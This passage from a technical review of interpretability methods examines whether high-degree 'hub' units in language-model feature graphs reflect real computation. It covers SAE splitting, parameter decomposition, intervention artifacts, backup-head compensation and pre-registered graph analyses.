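Swapping J-lens vectors had a weak positive effect on which word the model reported. Tests on translation and typing errors worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the experiments or because Qwen is a weaker model. On factual questions with a hidden intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda thinks these questions may have been too easy, with answers too closely related to that step.

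He considers the core claims replicated, but none of the experiments he reports measures connectivity. He is also less convinced by the detailed claims about structure, which include the connectivity results, and suspects some may not hold in other models.

Other tests have mostly examined what the lens reads. *J-Space* (2026) reproduced the spider example on a small version of Google's Gemma 3, where "spiders" was the top token in layers 22 to 24 of 34. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The failure may reflect the size of these models, which are far smaller and older than Claude. Still, it is a reason not to assume the method works on every transformer.

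At least one follow-up, a study of a modified version called the R-lens, has examined gain. In a comment on the study, Viswanath mentions a measurement of MLP gain in its appendix and asks whether attention was also tested. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides both lenses for eight models. With these and the models' weights, researchers could repeat the tests on J-lens vectors without training an SAE.

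## From a high score to a claim about computation: the argument and its objections

Researchers who find a group of high-scoring units often want to conclude that the group is a functional part of the network. Papers rarely spell out the reasoning, but it needs four premises:

1. The chosen units are parts that the network uses.
2. The edges measure how these parts influence one another in normal operation.
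3. A unit with many strong edges is widely used.
4. Units with similar scores do similar work.

Any of these four can fail while the others hold. If each held independently for 80% of the units in a group, all four would hold for about 41% of them.

### Are the units parts that the network uses?

Two dictionaries trained on the same activations can produce different hubs. In the six-unit network, splitting c into two half-strength features made the hub disappear. The hub also disappears if each of the two features has all of c's edges at full strength but is active in only half of the contexts, because averaging over all contexts halves the edge strengths.

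A researcher can instead average each edge only over the contexts where both its units are active. This restores the hub, but the split now inflates the degrees of its neighbors. The table gives each unit's in-degree and out-degree.

| Unit | Before the split | After, averaged over all contexts | After, averaged over active contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| b | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |
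| c, or each half of it | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| d | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| e | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| f | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |

Strengths are a little more robust to splitting. Each half of c has an in-strength of 0.85 and an out-strength of 0.8, both above the new average of 0.66. But if the dictionary splits c four ways, each part has an in-strength and an out-strength of only about 0.4, below the average of 0.51.

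In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs could avoid this problem by finding one correct set of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into simpler ones).

One test of completeness was to add features from larger SAEs to smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. If a feature improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768 features. One of those 657 was active on the phrase "make sure".

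One way to test whether features are atomic is to train a second SAE on the feature directions of a large one. In one experiment, this broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people and Germany, among others. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the large SAE's directions, so the breakdown is far from complete. Training encourages larger SAEs to merge concepts in this way because it rewards using few features at a time, and a single "blue square" feature can replace separate features for "blue" and "square". A merged feature could have the edges of both its parts, so a larger SAE may create hubs as well as remove them.

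Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found that some features are inactive in many of the contexts they seem to represent. They had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, and checked whether the feature activated on them. Of the 1,347 features with clear interpretations, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer. Most features were fairly reliable, but average reliability fell as dictionaries got wider. A hub that is inactive in half of its contexts can lose half of its averaged influence to other features.

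Features can still be useful without being canonical. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, and note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. When counting degrees, a researcher can also merge features with similar directions before adding up their edges. A claim about the merged group is less precise, but depends less on how finely the dictionary divides a concept.

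### Parameter decomposition

Another approach is to look for units in the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed such a method, mostly at the company Goodfire. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Subcomponent c reads one direction, V_c, and writes along another, U_c, so it has an incoming and an outgoing side. A separate network learns to predict which subcomponents matter at each token. During training, the method removes the others in many combinations, some chosen to change the output as much as possible, and penalizes any change that results.

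In the web version of the paper, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) explain why this should prevent splitting. If the method split one mechanism into many narrow copies and marked only one as necessary on each input, some random combinations would leave several copies on at once, making the mechanism's output too large.

They tested this on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The main decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents but used only about 10,000. When they varied the capacity from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed roughly constant and the reconstruction quality changed little. This is good evidence that extra capacity doesn't cause splitting.

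Another of their results is weaker than it looks. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one close match in the largest, versus 57% of features when the team compared a small transcoder with a large one. But a subcomponent with no close match also counts in the method's favor, and separate runs of the method don't agree very well.

Bushnaq and colleagues matched each direction in one run to the most similar direction in a run with a different random seed. The average cosine was 0.52 for the directions that subcomponents read and 0.48 for those they write. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's output, reached 0.81. Whole subcomponents, which have to match in both the direction they read and the direction they write, averaged 0.28. A hub in one run may therefore have no counterpart in another. The researchers suggest that a network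 may have a space of equally good decompositions.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, also argue that the weights alone don't determine a unique decomposition. Their method ties each weight component to a feature of the activations. They then score the interaction between components 1 and 2 as

E[g_2 e_1] (u_1 · v_2)

where u_1 is the direction that component 1 writes, v_2 is the direction that component 2 reads, e_1 is the size of component 1's contribution, and g_2 is 1 when component 2 is active and 0 otherwise. This is a virtual weight multiplied by a measure of joint activity, so it could serve as an edge in a degree count.

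The two methods were compared on one weight matrix of Gemma 2 2B. An AI judge saw four texts that activated a component and one that didn't, and had to find the odd one out. It was right 62% of the time for the new method's components and 20% for the Goodfire method's, which is no better than guessing. The Goodfire components did well on a similar test in the four-layer model, so the Goodfire method may just be hard to scale. But the new method learns a dictionary of activation features along with the weight components, so it may have the same problems as SAEs.

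For now, parameter decomposition seems to produce units that are more stable across dictionary sizes, but not across training seeds.

### Do the edges measure influence in normal operation?

An ablation or patch can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose two neurons' activations always lie within a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. One run gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Patching the first neuron's value from the first run into the second gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the center and therefore outside the circle.

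They found that three common kinds of intervention moved activations away from their normal distribution. This is harmless if the shift doesn't affect later layers, but it is a serious problem if it activates a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs, because the experiment may then produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tried to measure how often this happens. After a successful intervention, they forced later neurons back into the ranges they normally have when the model gives the same answer. If the answer changed, it had depended on abnormal activity. The answer changed in at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia models. It changed in about 30% in one test on Qwen2.5-7B, but that test deliberately prevented the intervention from using the main directions in which activations vary.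 The check also misses many cases in which each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is abnormal. Even so, the results suggest that ordinary patching usually doesn't depend on abnormal activity, at least in the older models.

A more common problem is that other units compensate, as in the redundancy example with b and c. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-2 small on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The model should continue with "Mary", and its score for "Mary" normally exceeds its score for "John" by 2.57. Removing the three attention heads that contribute most to this margin changes it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

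Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured where the compensation comes from on the same kind of sentence. They split the harm to the margin into four terms:

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution of the removed heads. R is the compensation from heads that normally suppress the right answer but do so less after the removal. B is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of rescaling before the output. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL produced a compensation of 0.97, made up of 0.32 from R, 0.51 from B and 0.14 from N.

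They then compared six Pythia models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 to the margin. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost. The largest, with 12 billion, recovered only about 0.12. Ablation will therefore underestimate a unit's importance much more in some models than in others. This difference might help explain why removing hubs did more damage in larger Qwen models, though Gupta and colleagues studied only one narrow skill.

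Compensation doesn't necessarily make the edges wrong. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it reflects an influence that was there all along. They had four language models judge whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried much of the signal. They then varied that signal gradually instead of removing it. The contribution of a later unit r to the verdict followed a straight line:

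E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here λ is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the signal is removed and −1 when it is reversed. If own_r is 1 and γ_r is −1.5, the unit contributes −0.5 in a normal run and +1 when the signal is removed. Ablating the signal therefore makes the unit appear to switch from opposing the verdict to supporting it, even though the slope is the same throughout.

Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the results at intermediate values well. The size of a unit's slope correlated with how closely its input weights aligned with the main neuron's output weights (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). For such units, the edge that ablation reveals is a real influence in normal operation, but ablation gives a wrong estimate of the unit's importance to the output.

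This reply doesn't cover a backup that does nothing until other units fail. Gong and colleagues prove that such a backup can have exactly the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant unit, so no score based on these measurements can distinguish the two. They instead measure each unit's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank units by the increase. This ranking identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score from the intact model.

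Edges also change with the prompt. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, this happened at an average of 12.4 pairs of neighboring layers for a newline and 7.6 for the word "sustainability". It also happened more often later in a text. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, so the relation is causal.

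The measurements covered whole layers, not units, so they are only indirect evidence about degrees. But they show how a weight graph could mislead. Suppose unit i has a virtual weight of 1 to a unit several layers later, and the next layer erases 60% of what i writes. The direct path is 1, the path through the next layer is −0.6, and the net influence is 0.4. Because the amount erased depends on the token and the context, no single number is right for every prompt. A researcher can report how much each edge varies and limit the claim to the kind of text tested.

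### Is a unit with many strong edges widely used?

A unit can influence many others without carrying any information about the input. Suppose a unit's activation is always 10 and it raises each of 1,000 later units by 1. Setting it to zero changes all 1,000, so its out-degree is very high, but replacing it with its average changes nothing, because its activation never varies. The network may depend on this constant, just as it depends on the constants b_j in its neurons.

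The token that marks the beginning of a text is a realistic example. In a transformer that reads from left to right, the token's position can't receive information from later tokens, so its activations are the same on every prompt that starts with the token. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) nevertheless found that the token received some of the credit for predictions in Qwen3 models. In one example, its share fell from 0.145 in the smallest model to 0.041 in the largest, which the paper interprets as less reliance on attention sinks.

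Multiplying each edge by the standard deviation of the sending unit's activation removes this problem, because a constant unit then has no outgoing edges. However, a unit that varies can still have many edges and no effect on the answer. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. A hub that raises the score of every token by 1 doesn't change these probabilities, since they depend only on differences between scores. A unit with a single edge that raises the score of "no" by 1 increases the probability of "no" to 64% and changes the answer.

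Gong and colleagues use a measure that captures this difference. It is based on the probability-weighted variance of the changes in the tokens' scores, as is Turner and colleagues' effectiveness score for virtual weights. This variance is 0 for the hub and 0.24 for the unit with one edge.

In real models, a decision can also depend largely on very few units. In the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues found that a single neuron in Llama 3 8B accounted for 53% of the model's total effect on the verdict. In each of the other three models, two neurons accounted for 54% to 57%. Ahmad and colleagues didn't measure these neurons' degrees, which may also be high, so the neurons aren't a clear counterexample. But a researcher looking only at degrees would have no reason to expect one neuron to matter so much for this task.

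High degree is better evidence that a unit is widely used if the units it sends to do different things. If a dictionary splits one receiver into ten features, the sender gains nine edges but no new uses. A more direct test is to count the separate tasks on which performance drops when a researcher removes the sender.

### Do units with similar scores do similar work?

Degree measures how much influence a unit has, but not what it transmits or to which units. A feature for plural subjects might have 5 strong inputs and 40 strong outputs, most of them to neurons that choose verb forms. A feature for France might also have 5 strong inputs and 40 strong outputs, but to neurons that retrieve its capital, language and currency. Grouping by degree puts these two features together despite their different roles.

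Units with similar connections can have opposite effects. Of the 68 units that responded to the main neurons in the true-or-false task, 52 worked against the signal and 16 reinforced it. The alignment of the weights predicted how strongly a unit responded, but not in which direction. A score based on absolute values would therefore group units that oppose the verdict with units that support it. The ratio of 52 to 16 may not apply to other units, because the researchers selected units that promote or suppress words about truth.

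The most reasonable defense of the premise is that units can do similar work without having similar content. The J-lens vectors for "spider" and "lightning" concern different things, but both seem to make a concept available to many parts of the model. If a researcher claims only that a group's members spread information widely, the premise may well be true. The researcher then has to test that claim, for example by checking whether removing any one member affects many kinds of task.

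To support a claim about content, the researcher needs more than two totals. They can compare complete lists of the units that each member influences, as Watanabe and colleagues suggested, and keep positive and negative effects separate. Even then, the members may work in separate circuits, like c and c′ in the doubled network. To call them one part of the network, the researcher also has to show that they work together.

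### Checks

Five checks answer most of these objections. They work best together, since a group can pass any one of them for an uninteresting reason.

One check is to choose the group on one set of prompts and measure it again on another, since some units will have scored high by chance. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, selected heads and settings on 1,000 prompts and tested them on 2,000 others. The new prompts were of the same type, so the test checks for chance but not for whether a result holds on other kinds of text. A claim about the model in general needs prompts from different domains and of different lengths.

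The researcher should also repeat the analysis with a second dictionary, ideally of a different size and from a different random seed, and check whether features that point in similar directions have similar scores in both. If most hubs have no match, they may be products of the dictionary, like the features that Delisle and Tan found had mostly disappeared in a second run. When the dictionaries have divided the same concepts differently, comparing the spaces that the hubs span is a fairer test than matching hubs one by one.

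A second type of edge helps rule out measurement artifacts. Weights and patching make a good pair because they have different weaknesses. The two can disagree even if both are correct. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that patching any one of several units can be enough to change a decision even though removing any one of them isn't. Such disagreement suggests redundancy, which a joint ablation can test for.

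Joint ablation means removing the whole group and comparing the damage with that from removing matched control groups. Gong and colleagues' study of backup heads is a useful model for building these controls. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, damage to the task and effect on the output. Removing these sets revealed the known backups no better than chance, so revealing them depended on which heads were removed and not just on how much the model changed.

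A study of hubs should match its controls on layer, activation, how often each unit is active and the length of each unit's output vector, but not on damage, which is the outcome of interest. If removing the hubs does more damage than removing any of 99 matched sets, the probability of this happening by chance is 1%. Measuring the damage on several tasks then shows whether the group has a specific function or just keeps the network stable.

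Finally, the researcher needs labels obtained without the graph. People or a language model can describe what each hub responds to without seeing its degrees, and do the same for matched units with ordinary scores. If more of the hubs than the matched units respond to broad concepts, for instance, the researcher has learned something about function from the scores. The labels must not use the same measurements as the edges, or the selection objection to the J-lens applies here too. It would be circular, for example, to label units by the tokens they promote and then show that they connect strongly to the output.

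### Declaring the graph in advance

Even with these checks, a researcher who tries many graphs and reports the best one can find hubs almost anywhere. *A Path Already Walked* therefore proposes a "graph contract", in which researchers declare, before making a claim, which components are nodes, how effects become edges, which prompts define the graph, which null model they will use and what behavior the graph should predict.

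For a claim about hubs, the contract might specify the SAE features in the middle layers as nodes, the strongest 1% of average patching effects as edges, and 2,000 general-knowledge questions as prompts. The null model could shuffle edges among equally active features in the same layer. The prediction could be that removing the top 100 features will lower accuracy on new questions more than removing any of 99 matched sets.

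The paper also lists eight claims that researchers could test in transformers, with a result that would count against each.

| Topic | Claim | Would fail if |
|---|---|---|
| Small-world structure | Units form tight clusters with short paths between them, more than in comparable random graphs, and hubs help to predict behavior | The structure matches random graphs and hubs predict no better than measures of single units |
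| Rich club | High-degree units connect to one another more than chance predicts and are often important | They don't, or the overlap with important units is random on a held-out test |
| Communities | Communities match functions that researchers labeled independently | The match is no better than chance |
| Routes | A mixture of rules for how signals travel predicts behavior better than any single rule | One rule does as well |
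| Motifs | Patterns of small motifs group fine-tuned models by behavior | The groups disappear with suitable null models |
| Steering | Units that control theory identifies as influential are also good targets for steering | The two sets don't overlap |
| Cost | Trained models balance computing cost and efficient connections better than matched alternatives | Other reasonable definitions of cost remove the effect |
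| Changes over time | Parts of a prompt produce recurring patterns of connection that relate to behavior | The patterns don't predict behavior on new data |

The tests of small-world structure and rich clubs are the most direct. For a first study, the paper recommends two or three families of models, one type of unit, a fixed family of prompts and two kinds of graph, one built from patching and one from correlated activations. In its worked example, the units are attention heads, the edges are patching effects, and the graph has to predict patching results on new prompts. The claim fails if the graph statistic is no higher than in the null model, or if it adds nothing to what the number of components already predicts.

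These rules would make results much easier to compare, but they leave two gaps. The paper says that null models should preserve each unit's degree, and such models can't show that a degree is unusually high. The rules also don't require a second dictionary, so a team could declare its features in advance, follow every rule and still find hubs that disappear when it retrains the SAE.
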